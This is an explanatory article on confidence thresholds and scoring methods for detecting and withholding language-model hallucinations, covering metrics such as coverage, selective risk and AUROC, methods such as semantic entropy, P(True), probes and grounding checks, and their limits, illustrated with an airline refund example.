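# Confidence thresholds for blocking AI hallucinations: how they work and what they miss

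## What a confidence gate does

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, write fluent answers to almost any question, but some of those answers are wrong. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if it is false or if the document the answer should be based on does not support it. A confidence gate is a filter between the model and the user. A scorer gives each answer a number meant to track how likely the answer is to be right, and the gate releases the answer only if that number reaches a fixed cut-off. A cut-off of 95 percent does not by itself guarantee that 95 of every 100 released answers are right.

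### One question, from prompt to release

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's assistant how long she has to claim a refund for a cancelled flight. The model writes "30 days". The scorer takes the question and the answer and returns 0.91. The cut-off is 0.95, so the gate withholds the answer, and the passenger instead gets a refusal, a fallback such as a link to the refund policy, or a member of staff. If the scorer had returned 0.96, she would have seen "30 days" with no sign that the answer had only just passed.

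*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses a risk score, r(x), on which high means suspect. The system answers question x only when r(x) ≤ τ, where τ is the cut-off. Many other papers use a confidence score, on which high means safe, and release answers that score at or above the cut-off. The airline's 0.91 is a confidence score. The gate works the same way with either score, but a reader who confuses the two will read every result backwards.

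A confidence gate comes after the model, so it can use the model's output as well as the input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this kind of rejector from a filter that screens inputs before they reach the model. A filter can detect a question unlike anything in the training data, but detecting an uncertain answer on a familiar topic requires a rejector with access to the output. That rejector is only as good as the confidence measure it uses.

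Wen, Yao and colleagues' 2025 survey of abstention in language models, *Know Your Limits*, suggests that after declining to answer, a system should ask the user for more detail or retrieve more documents.

### Which errors count

Whether "30 days" is a hallucination depends on what the checker compares it with. Suppose the assistant received the airline's policy document with the question, and the document gives a limit of 14 days but is out of date, because the real limit is now 30. The answer "30 days" is then true, but the document doesn't support it.

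In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied systems that compress a news article into one sentence. They counted any phrase the article did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. Their raters found hallucinations in more than 70 percent of the summaries, and over 90 percent of the material the systems had added from outside the article was false. Those rates apply to the models of 2020, but the definition is still in use.

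Once people began to ask models questions with no document attached, the word "hallucination" came to cover factual errors as well. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace that change and propose that every study state its reference world (a document, a database, the facts at large) and which source takes priority when two conflict. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) prefer to leave factual error out of the definition and count text as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Their example is a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer was false, since Paris had hosted the Games, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. A gate that blocked every hallucination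 in their sense would still release the answer and misinform the user.

So a detector's figures mean little unless the reader knows how the labels define hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tests two cases separately, with one test set for answers that should follow retrieved documents and three for answers that draw only on the model's training.

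### Four outcomes

In an example with invented numbers, the airline's assistant answers 1,000 questions, and someone who knows the right answers labels every reply, including those the gate withheld. Hallucinations appear in 200 of the replies, so the base rate is 20 percent.

| | Released | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 100 (false alarms) | 800 |
| Hallucinations | 35 (misses) | 165 (caught) | 200 |
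| Total | 735 | 265 | 1,000 |

Six rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | released ÷ all answers = 735 ÷ 1,000 | 73.5% |
| Released error rate | misses ÷ released = 35 ÷ 735 | 4.8% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ correct answers = 100 ÷ 800 | 12.5% |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ hallucinations = 35 ÷ 200 | 17.5% |
| Precision | caught ÷ withheld = 165 ÷ 265 | 62.3% |
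| Recall | caught ÷ hallucinations = 165 ÷ 200 | 82.5% |

Coverage and the released error rate (many papers call it selective risk) should be reported together, because either one alone is easy to make look good. A gate that withholds everything never releases an error, but its coverage is zero and, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, its selective risk is undefined.

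Precision and recall depend on which outcome counts as positive. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, treats a hallucination as the positive case, as the table does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* treats a correct answer as the positive case when it assesses its scores. Under that convention, the airline's gate has a precision of 700 ÷ 735, or 95.2 percent, even though it blocks the same answers. Refusal rates also depend on what is counted. Wen and colleagues describe an "over-conservativeness" score that counts every refusal of an answerable question, whether or not the withheld answer was right. If all 1,000 questions were answerable, the airline's gate would score 26.5 percent on that measure, compared with a false-alarm rate of 12.5 percent.

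The released error rate also depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the released error rate is bm ÷ (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)). When the same gate is used on harder questions, where 40 percent of answers contain a hallucination, the released error rate rises from 4.8 to 11.8 percent, even on the generous assumption that m and f stay the same.

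### What AUROC measures

The table shows results for a single cut-off. Lowering the cut-off lets more answers through, both right and wrong. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, and the airline's gate is one point on it. Papers on hallucination detection quote the area under this curve, AUROC, more than any other figure. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks riskier than a randomly chosen right one. In its glossary, *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) defines 0.5 as no signal and 1.0 as a perfect ranking.

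AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Rescaling them all to between 0.95 and 1 without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a gate with a cut-off of 0.95 would then release every answer.

AUROC also doesn't show where in the ranking the mistakes fall. Suppose two scorers rank the same 1,000 answers, with high scores meaning safe. Scorer A places 180 of the 200 hallucinations below every correct answer but gives the other 20 the highest scores. Scorer B places all 200 hallucinations below 720 of the correct answers and above the other 80. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. A cut-off on B's scores can release 720 answers without an error. The lowest error rate any cut-off can achieve with A is 20 in 820, about 2.4 percent, and a stricter cut-off raises it: if only the top 100 answers pass, 20 of them are wrong.

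Phillips and colleagues found something close to scorer A in practice. They tested four small open models, using scores that measure how widely a model's output spreads over alternatives. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, these scores could not bring the released error rate down to 15 percent at any useful coverage. The researchers note that larger models may behave differently, but the arithmetic confirms their general warning that a strong AUROC does not imply a reliable gate at a strict target.

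Results at particular cut-offs are therefore more informative. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two confidence scores for the open model Qwen-7B on school science questions. One averages the likelihoods of the words in the answer, and the other comes from the model's check of its own answer. If the system must answer 80 percent of the questions, 36.9 percent of the released answers are wrong with the likelihood score and 27.1 percent with the self-check. If at most 10 percent of released answers may be wrong, the system can answer only 0.9 percent of the questions with the likelihood score, but 46.3 percent with the self-check. The self-check seems to make the gate usable under the 10 percent error limit, though its benefit looks modest when the system must answer 80 percent of the questions.

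AUROC is still worth reporting because it is much less sensitive to the base rate than precision is. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) reports that one detector, RadFlag, ranked the answers of the medical model MedGemma-4B worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.37. RadFlag still scored 0.73 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly precision averaged over cut-offs. That score is unimpressive because 76.5 percent of the model's answers contained hallucinations, so flags assigned at random would have been right about three times in four.

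### What "95 percent" can mean

Read most literally, a score of 0.95 means that the answer has a 95 percent chance of being right. That requires calibration, which means that stated confidence matches observed accuracy. A cut-off of 0.95 can also be read as a claim about the whole batch, that at most 5 percent of the released answers are wrong. If every score were a true probability, the cut-off would keep the error rate below 5 percent, since each released answer would have at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong and many would have less.

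A batch of answers can meet the target even if some groups of answers within it do not. The airline's gate meets the batch target, with errors in 4.8 percent of its 735 released answers. Suppose that 135 of those answers scored 0.95 or 0.96, just above the threshold, and that 23 of them were wrong. An answer with such a score would be right only about 83 percent of the time. The batch still meets the target because the other 600 answers contain only 12 errors. A passenger whose answer barely passed therefore has a much weaker assurance than the average suggests.

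Someone selling a detector may instead mean that it has 95 percent recall, which is the share of hallucinations it catches. The airline's gate falls well short of that, at 82.5 percent. Even with 95 percent recall, a larger share of the released answers can be wrong than the 5 percent of hallucinations missed. If 600 of 1,000 answers contain hallucinations, the detector catches 570 and releases 30. If it also releases 300 of the 400 correct answers, one in eleven released answers is wrong.

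The 4.8 percent comes from one sample of 735 released answers, and the long-run error rate could be higher. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a standard upper bound to account for this. Here, the bound is the error rate at which a sample of 735 answers would contain 35 or fewer errors with only a small probability δ. For δ = 0.05, that rate is about 6.3 percent, so the airline can say with 95 percent confidence that its released error rate is below 6.3 percent. To say the same of 5 percent, it would have needed 26 or fewer errors. The calculation assumes that the airline fixed its cut-off before looking at the labels.

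The confidence level accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. It doesn't measure how likely any single answer is to be correct, so careful papers state it separately from the error target. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's main result, an image classifier allowed five guesses per picture answered for almost 60 percent of the pictures and, with probability 99.9 percent, missed the right label in at most 2 percent of those. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also separates the confidence level from the error target for language models. Its method takes a target error rate, computes an upper confidence bound on the error at each cut-off, and picks the most permissive cut-off whose bound meets the target.

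### From cheque readers to language models

The idea is older than machine learning. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) deals with machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print made some characters ambiguous, so Chow's design had a channel for each character and another for rejection. He derived the system with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, and wrote that undetected errors were usually the most serious concern.

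Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. Kanal's 1974 review, *Patterns in Pattern Recognition*, gives the rule as rejecting whenever the probability of error exceeds a threshold t, which in Chow's scheme reflects how undesirable errors and rejections are. With t at 0.05, this is the original form of the 95 percent cut-off. Chow could compute the probability of error because he took the statistics of the print and the noise as given. Nobody has such statistics for a language model's answers, so the gate has to rely on the score instead.

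Selective prediction is the study of models that may decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces its modern form to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 recast the problem as a trade-off between risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this approach to deep neural networks and observed that the confidence score need not be a probability, as long as riskier cases score lower. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) calls the rule that returns or withholds a prediction a "gating function".

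Wen and colleagues describe the usual method for language models as estimating confidence and abstaining when it falls below a threshold. They treat low confidence as only one of three reasons to decline. The other two are that the question has no answer or is too ambiguous to have one, and that the reply conflicts with human values. They note that both are hard to express as a model's confidence in its output. If the passenger had asked about "my flight" while holding two bookings, a scorer might well have returned 0.97 for an answer about the wrong one.

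## Confidence scores taken from the model itself

The airline's scorer could have calculated the 0.91 it gave "30 days" in several ways. The score could be a probability that the model computed while writing the answer, the share of repeated answers that agree with it, the model's rating of its own work, or the output of a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. None of these methods needs a reference document, but they differ in how much computation and what access to the model they require. A cut-off of 0.95 also sets a different requirement for each.

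### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one, so each token in the finished answer has the probability it was given when it was picked. Combining these probabilities into a confidence score takes no further calls to the model, but the provider must return them along with the text. Researchers call scores with this requirement white-box, and scores that need only the text black-box.

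*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) defines six white-box scores that use a single answer. Three of them are easy to calculate by hand, and for all three a high score indicates a lower risk of hallucination.

| Score | Formula for L tokens | Ten tokens, all at 0.95 | Fifty tokens, 49 at 0.99 and one at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
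| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Length-normalised probability | (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Minimum token probability | the smallest p | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Whether an answer passes a cut-off of 0.95 depends on the formula used to score it. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.95 at each token passes on its length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but fails on the plain product, which is about 0.60. The product shrinks with every token added, so a twenty-token answer with the same probability at each token would score 0.36.

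Taking the mean removes the penalty on length, but high scores on most tokens can hide a low score on one. Suppose that in the fifty-token answer the token at 0.30 is the number of days, the one token the passenger cares about. The other 49 lift the mean to 0.97, which is enough to pass. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, normalise for length but concede that it has some empirical success and little theoretical justification.

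The remaining white-box scores also use the tokens the model did not pick. Probability margin is the average difference in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely. Token entropy, −Σ p ln p over the leading candidates at a position, is high when the probability is spread evenly among them and low when one candidate has most of it. Scorers then average the entropy over the answer or take its highest value.

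The choice of formula can decide whether a score works at all. On GPT-4o-mini's answers to one set of maths problems, Chauhan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.53 for the sequence probability, 0.79 for the length-normalised version and 0.85 for average token entropy. The choice of model matters as much. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.54, close to guessing, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

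*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the average and peak token entropy of one answer into a score, after comparing them with a reference distribution. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the score did better than every other single-pass black-box method in the comparison (the paper counts access to token scores as black-box) and was statistically indistinguishable from methods that sample many answers. If it is as good as those methods, most repeated sampling wastes money. However, finding no statistical difference does not establish that they are equally good, and the result needs confirmation on other models.

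Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the claim. A model may split its probability between "You have 30 days" and "Claims close after 30 days", so each sentence gets a low probability even though both make the same claim.

### Agreement between samples

A more direct way to check the claim is to ask the model the same question again. The scorer generates m more answers to the same prompt, compares each with the original answer and averages the results. These extra answers must be generated at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one.

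Agreement can be measured in different ways. Exact match rate is the share of the m samples identical to the original, so it counts "30 days" and "thirty days" as a disagreement. Entailment probability avoids this by using a second, smaller language model to estimate how likely it is that one text implies the other. The estimate is made in both directions and averaged over the samples. Non-contradiction probability uses the same small model but penalises only outright conflict, so a sample that adds a detail doesn't lower the score. Cosine similarity converts each answer to a vector and measures how closely the vectors align.

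All of these scores work with any model that returns text, but they take extra time and computing. When m is ten, as in Chauhan and colleagues' tests, the system generates eleven answers for every one it may release, then makes at least ten comparisons. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package that computes these scores and others.

A small m also makes the score coarse. With ten samples, the exact match rate moves in steps of 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.95 releases an answer only if all ten samples match it. A cut-off of 0.91 would have the same effect.

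### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measure how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Their method has three steps.

1. Sample M answers to the question. They use ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, which lets "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share a group. GPT-3.5 made these judgements in their main experiments.
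3. Give each group c a probability P(c) and compute the entropy, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), in units called nats.

In the standard version, each group's probability, P(c), comes from the token probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that the groups sum to 1. A discrete version needs only the text of the answers and sets P(c) to the share of samples in the group. High entropy is a sign that the answer may be hallucinated.

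Suppose the airline's model gives ten answers, of which seven mean 30 days, two mean 14 days and one means 60 days. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), about 0.80 nats. If all ten mean 30 days, it is 0. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) turns this into a score where higher means safer by dividing the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of answers, and subtracting the result from 1.

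| How ten answers split by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| ten different meanings | 2.30 | 0 |

With ten answers, the score cannot fall between 0.86 and 1, so a cut-off of 0.95 again requires all ten to agree. The score can pass that cut-off with one differing answer only if there are at least 27 answers.

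The entropy is calculated from the whole set of answers, so it doesn't depend on which one the system is about to release. In the 7, 2, 1 case, the score is 0.65 whether the passenger would see "30 days" or the lone "60 days". Exact match and entailment scores differ between the two because they compare every sample with the original.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes with them. They then graded a separate answer, sampled at temperature 0.1, as the model's best attempt.

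Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for a self-assessment score and 0.687 for a classifier on the model's activations. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the standard one.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary" because they change with the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They exclude errors a model makes consistently, whether from misconceptions in its training data, faulty reasoning or training that rewards a false answer. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, the value that indicates the least risk. The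 0.790 figure includes mistakes of every kind, so they describe it as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. The unadjusted figure is the right one for a gate, because a wrong answer misleads the user whatever caused it.

The grouping step also makes mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The method treated these as two meanings because the year alone does not entail the exact date, so it flagged a correct answer.

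On newer models, semantic entropy has lost some of its lead. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, Chauhan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.69 for semantic entropy and 0.81 for plain entailment probability. On SimpleQA, both score 0.82. Gemini answers 93 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but 31 percent of those in SimpleQA. A likely explanation is that on questions the model usually gets right, most sets of samples fall into one group and have a semantic entropy of zero, so the score can't rank them, while entailment probabilities still vary a little. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, a companion to Bouchard and Chauhan's paper of the same name, also warns that entailment-style scorers lose their power when the samples vary little.

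*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) develops a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that takes much less computation.

Longer answers take more steps to score, because two accurate paragraphs about the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Each claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions.

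Chauhan and colleagues sample ten more paragraphs instead of using questions, and score each claim by the average probability that those paragraphs entail it. On paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms, this gave AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.72, depending on the model. Besides the ten extra paragraphs, each answer needs 21 calls to a second model to extract and merge the claims. Every claim must also be checked for entailment against every sample. Their paragraphs contained about 32 claims on average, which comes to at least 320 checks.

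### Asking the model

Self-assessment takes much less computation than sampling. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a score called P(True) in 2022. The model receives the question and its own answer and must classify the answer as true or false. The score is the probability it assigns to the token "True". Computing it requires one short extra call to the model and access to that token's probability.

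Farquhar and colleagues tested a more elaborate form of P(True). Their prompt first lists the ten sampled answers as brainstormed alternatives, and it can include up to 20 solved examples that show whether an earlier answer was right. This version takes as much computation as semantic entropy and also uses graded answers.

To get a stated confidence score without token probabilities, the system asks the model to write down how sure it is, as a number or in words. Tian and colleagues proposed this method in 2023. Chauhan and colleagues offer the model six levels and convert them to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. On this scale, a cut-off of 0.95 releases an answer only if the model chose the top level. Bouchard and Chauhan use three replies, "Correct", "I am not sure" and "Incorrect", scored as 1, 0.5 and 0. They ask for the rating in a new query that leaves out the earlier conversation.

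P(True) ranks answers better than stated confidence does. Chauhan and colleagues compared the two on four models and eight sets of tasks, and P(True) had the higher AUROC in 30 of the 32 cases. On HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.55 for stated confidence. Stated confidence does worse partly because it has only a few levels, which leaves many answers tied. Models also tend to state more confidence than their accuracy warrants.

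P(True) works much better for some models than others. It was the best single score for Gemini 2.5 Flash on both sets of maths problems, at 0.86. For GPT-4o, it reached only 0.68 and 0.64 on the same sets, well behind plain sequence probability at 0.82 and 0.81. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, but size alone can't explain a gap like this between two large commercial systems.

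The request can also go to a different model, which researchers call a judge. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) had four judges rate the answers of Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four datasets. The judges were the model that wrote the answer, the other two generators, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 11 of the 12 combinations of generator and dataset, the best judge was a model other than the one that wrote the answer. This is not strong evidence against self-judging, because three of the four judges were other models, so chance alone would produce about nine.

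### Reading the activations

Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which later layers use to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. To build one, a developer collects answers, grades them right or wrong, and records the hidden state h for each. The developer then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Scoring a new answer then takes only one evaluation of this formula. The developer needs access to the hidden states, so in practice the model must be open or the developer must be its provider.

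Kadavath and colleagues retrained their whole model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. For their comparison, Farquhar and colleagues used a simplified version, an activation classifier trained on the model's final hidden state. Its AUROC was 0.687 when it was trained and tested on the same kind of question, and lower when the training questions came from the other datasets.

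*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear probes to predict semantic entropy, rather than correctness, from the model's hidden states. The developer has to sample repeatedly only during training, and needs no graded answers to build the probe. The probe presumably shares semantic entropy's weakness, since it is trained to score a wrong answer as safe if the model gives it consistently.

In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) later extended the idea by attaching larger trained modules, called uncertainty heads, to the language model. Obeso and colleagues (2025) and Han and colleagues (2025) extended it by training probes for long answers, where a single score for the whole text would give little indication of which statement is wrong.

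A probe's performance depends on which layer it uses. In *DECK*, Chauhan trained probes on Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions, then tested them on unanswerable questions, where the model usually makes something up. A final-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.72 on trivia and 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. In a second run at higher numerical precision, probes on layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 scored 0.63, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.43 on the unanswerable questions. After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was still distinguishable from chance. The confidence intervals are wide and the results cover only one model, so the layers may rank differently elsewhere. The drop in AUROC from trivia to unanswerable questions is better supported, since it appeared with and without compression of the model.

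### Combined scores

Because these scores fail in different cases, several groups have tried combining them. Bouchard and Chauhan use a weighted average, s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. They tune the weights on a set of graded answers, either to maximise AUROC or to get the best result at one cut-off.

In their preprint, Bouchard and Chauhan tested the method on two long-outdated models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, using 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and 15 samples per question. On Gemini's answers, the ensemble ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six benchmarks. The judges did worst. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best black-box score reached 0.88 and the best judge 0.51. The judges were the same two models, and they had only three possible replies, which left little to rank, so these results are weak evidence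 about judges in general.

In the preprint, Gemini answered 28 percent of one set of real Google queries correctly. Among the answers whose best black-box score passed a cut-off of 0.6, accuracy was 63 percent. A gate at that cut-off would have more than doubled accuracy, but 37 percent of the answers it let through would still have been wrong.

In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Bouchard and Chauhan still report that the ensemble typically beats its components. In the companion paper, which tested four generators on six benchmarks, the ensemble outperformed the best single score in 18 of 24 cases by AUROC and in 16 by F1, a measure that balances precision and recall at one cut-off.

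Ensembles did better in Chauhan and colleagues' 2026 study, which tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the Flash and Pro versions of Gemini 2.5 on short questions, code and long answers. Besides the weighted average, they tried logistic regression (the same kind of classifier as the probe above) and two methods that combine many decision trees. The best ensemble beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, and some gains appeared with only 100 graded answers.

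The researchers picked the best single score using the test data, which favours the single scores, but the 30 wins go to the best of four ways of combining scores, which favours the ensembles. The gains are often small. On code, AUROC rose by 0.01 or 0.02, while for Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the harder set of maths problems it rose from 0.83 to 0.90. The case for logistic regression is also unsettled. The 2026 study recommends it as the best balance of performance and stability, but Bouchard and Chauhan's preprint had found that most of the single scores beat it.

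Much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of authors who also develop the UQLM package, most of them current or former employees of CVS Health. Chauhan's *DECK* study also uses the package, but its results are less encouraging. On trivia questions, the best black-box, white-box and judge scores were between 0.79 and 0.84 for Llama-3-8B, but between 0.63 and 0.68 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but their remaining mistakes are harder to detect. Neither this study nor the ensemble study tested answers from a flagship model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the decline has continued.

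### What remains when the provider hides the numbers

The table shows what each kind of score requires. The last column refers only to computing the score. Choosing a cut-off always requires graded answers.

| Score | Extra work per answer | Access needed | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | token probabilities | no |
| Agreement, ten samples | 10 generations, 10 or more comparisons | text | no |
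| Semantic entropy, discrete | 9 or 10 generations, up to 55 comparisons | text | no |
| P(True), basic form | one short call | probability of the token "True" | no |
| Stated confidence | one short call | text | no |
| Activation probe | one weighted sum | hidden states | yes, if it predicts correctness |
| Ensemble | the sum of its parts | whatever its parts need | yes, 100 or more |

Access to token probabilities can change after a model's release. GPT-4 did not return them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they devised the discrete version. By the time the paper appeared, GPT-4 had begun to return them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash return token probabilities but not hidden states, so only the provider can use probes.

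If only the text is available, a system can still use agreement between samples, discrete semantic entropy, stated confidence and judges. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that an ensemble of black-box scores is nearly as good as the full set. Their AUROCs support that for factual questions, but less so for maths.

| Model | Hard maths: text only | Hard maths: one answer's token probabilities only | Hard maths: all scores | SimpleQA: text only | SimpleQA: one answer's token probabilities only | SimpleQA: all scores |
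|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC on the maths problems falls by 0.12 without access to probabilities. Most of the drop probably comes from losing P(True), which reached 0.86 on this set by itself and which neither restricted ensemble could use. In principle, a developer could recover P(True) from text alone by asking for the true-or-false verdict many times and counting the replies, but this would take more calls.

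Another workaround is to pass the finished answer through an open model and use that model's token probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that these probabilities measure the open model's uncertainty about the text, not the generator's. An open model that wasn't trained on the airline's policy might assign "30 days" and "14 days" equal probability, even if the airline's assistant was trained on it.

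Token probabilities can also mislead when a model's reasoning is hidden. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but a provider may return only the final answer. Any token probabilities returned with it are conditional on reasoning the user can't see. Suppose the airline's model reasons its way to "30 days" in seven runs out of ten and to "14 days" in the other three. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the model only has to copy it, so the answer tokens may score 0.99 in all ten runs. A threshold on token probability would then pass all ten answers. Measuring agreement between samples would reveal the split, because the model reasons from the start for each sample.

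This may partly explain why token probabilities are so uninformative for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, and so useful for GPT-4o, which does not. Chauhan and colleagues did not test that explanation, and the two models differ in many other ways.

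## Scores that compare the answer with a source

If the airline's assistant receives the refund policy along with each question, a scorer can compare "30 days" with the policy without using the model's confidence. The result, called a grounding score, measures how well a given document supports the answer. It can catch a wrong deadline even when the model repeats it in every sample.

A grounding score measures how well the supplied text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. Cloud APIM's *Faithfulness (Hallucination detection)*, which documents a check in the company's API-management software, gives an example in which the source states the Eiffel Tower's location and year of construction, and the answer adds that the tower is 330 metres tall. That claim is true but scores 0 because the source doesn't mention the height. Conversely, a false answer that agrees with an outdated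 source scores well.

### From source to score

Most grounding scorers follow some version of these steps.

1. Obtain a source text, either from the application or through a search.
2. Split the answer into claims that a checker can test one at a time.
3. Estimate how well the source supports each claim.
4. Combine the estimates into one score for the answer.

Suppose the policy reads: "Passengers may claim a refund within 14 days of a cancellation. The airline pays refunds to the original card within seven days." The assistant writes: "You have 30 days to claim a refund. It will reach your original card within a week." The answer makes three claims. A checker that gives supported claims high scores might give the deadline 0.03, the card 0.98 and the payment time 0.96.

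Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a document collection and adds the best matches to the prompt. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a fact-checking step for such answers, separate from a hallucination check that needs no documents. A checker can reuse the passages the model received, but then it won't detect that the search returned last year's policy. If it runs its own search instead, it can mark a correct claim as unsupported because the search missed the passage that supports it.

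A tool that splits the assistant's answer only at full stops gives a single score to the two claims in the second sentence. The splitter also has to replace "it" with "the refund", because "it" is unclear once the sentence stands alone. Splitting can also drop a condition, turning "If the airline cancelled your flight, you have 14 days" into "You have 14 days", which is wrong for a passenger who cancelled her own booking. OpenAI's tutorial *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* recommends checking each sentence separately and also the reply as a whole, to keep the context.

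Many scorers test a claim with the same kind of entailment model used to compare samples, but give it the source and the claim. The model assigns probabilities to three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither). The 30-day claim contradicts the policy. A claim that the airline also refunds seat fees would be neutral, because the policy doesn't mention them. A gate that uses only the entailment probability would treat the two claims alike. The labels still help people who review withheld answers, because a neutral label may only mean that the source is incomplete.

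Some checkers compare the claim with one piece of the source at a time. OxideShield's *hallucination guard*, from a small security vendor, scores the claim against each sentence of the source and takes the highest entailment probability as the claim's support. It also takes the highest contradiction score. A claim that depends on two sentences together can fail this test. For example, if the policy gives 14 days and a booking record dates the cancellation to 3 March, neither sentence alone supports "You have until 17 March". Longer sources also create more chances for a spurious match.

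A general-purpose language model can do the same job from a written prompt, and it can combine passages or follow a calculation. In OpenAI's tutorial, GPT-4o gives each sentence 0 or 1 for factual accuracy, relevance, compliance with company policy and coherence with the conversation. A sentence passes only if it scores 1 on all four, so a well-supported sentence fails if it is off topic.

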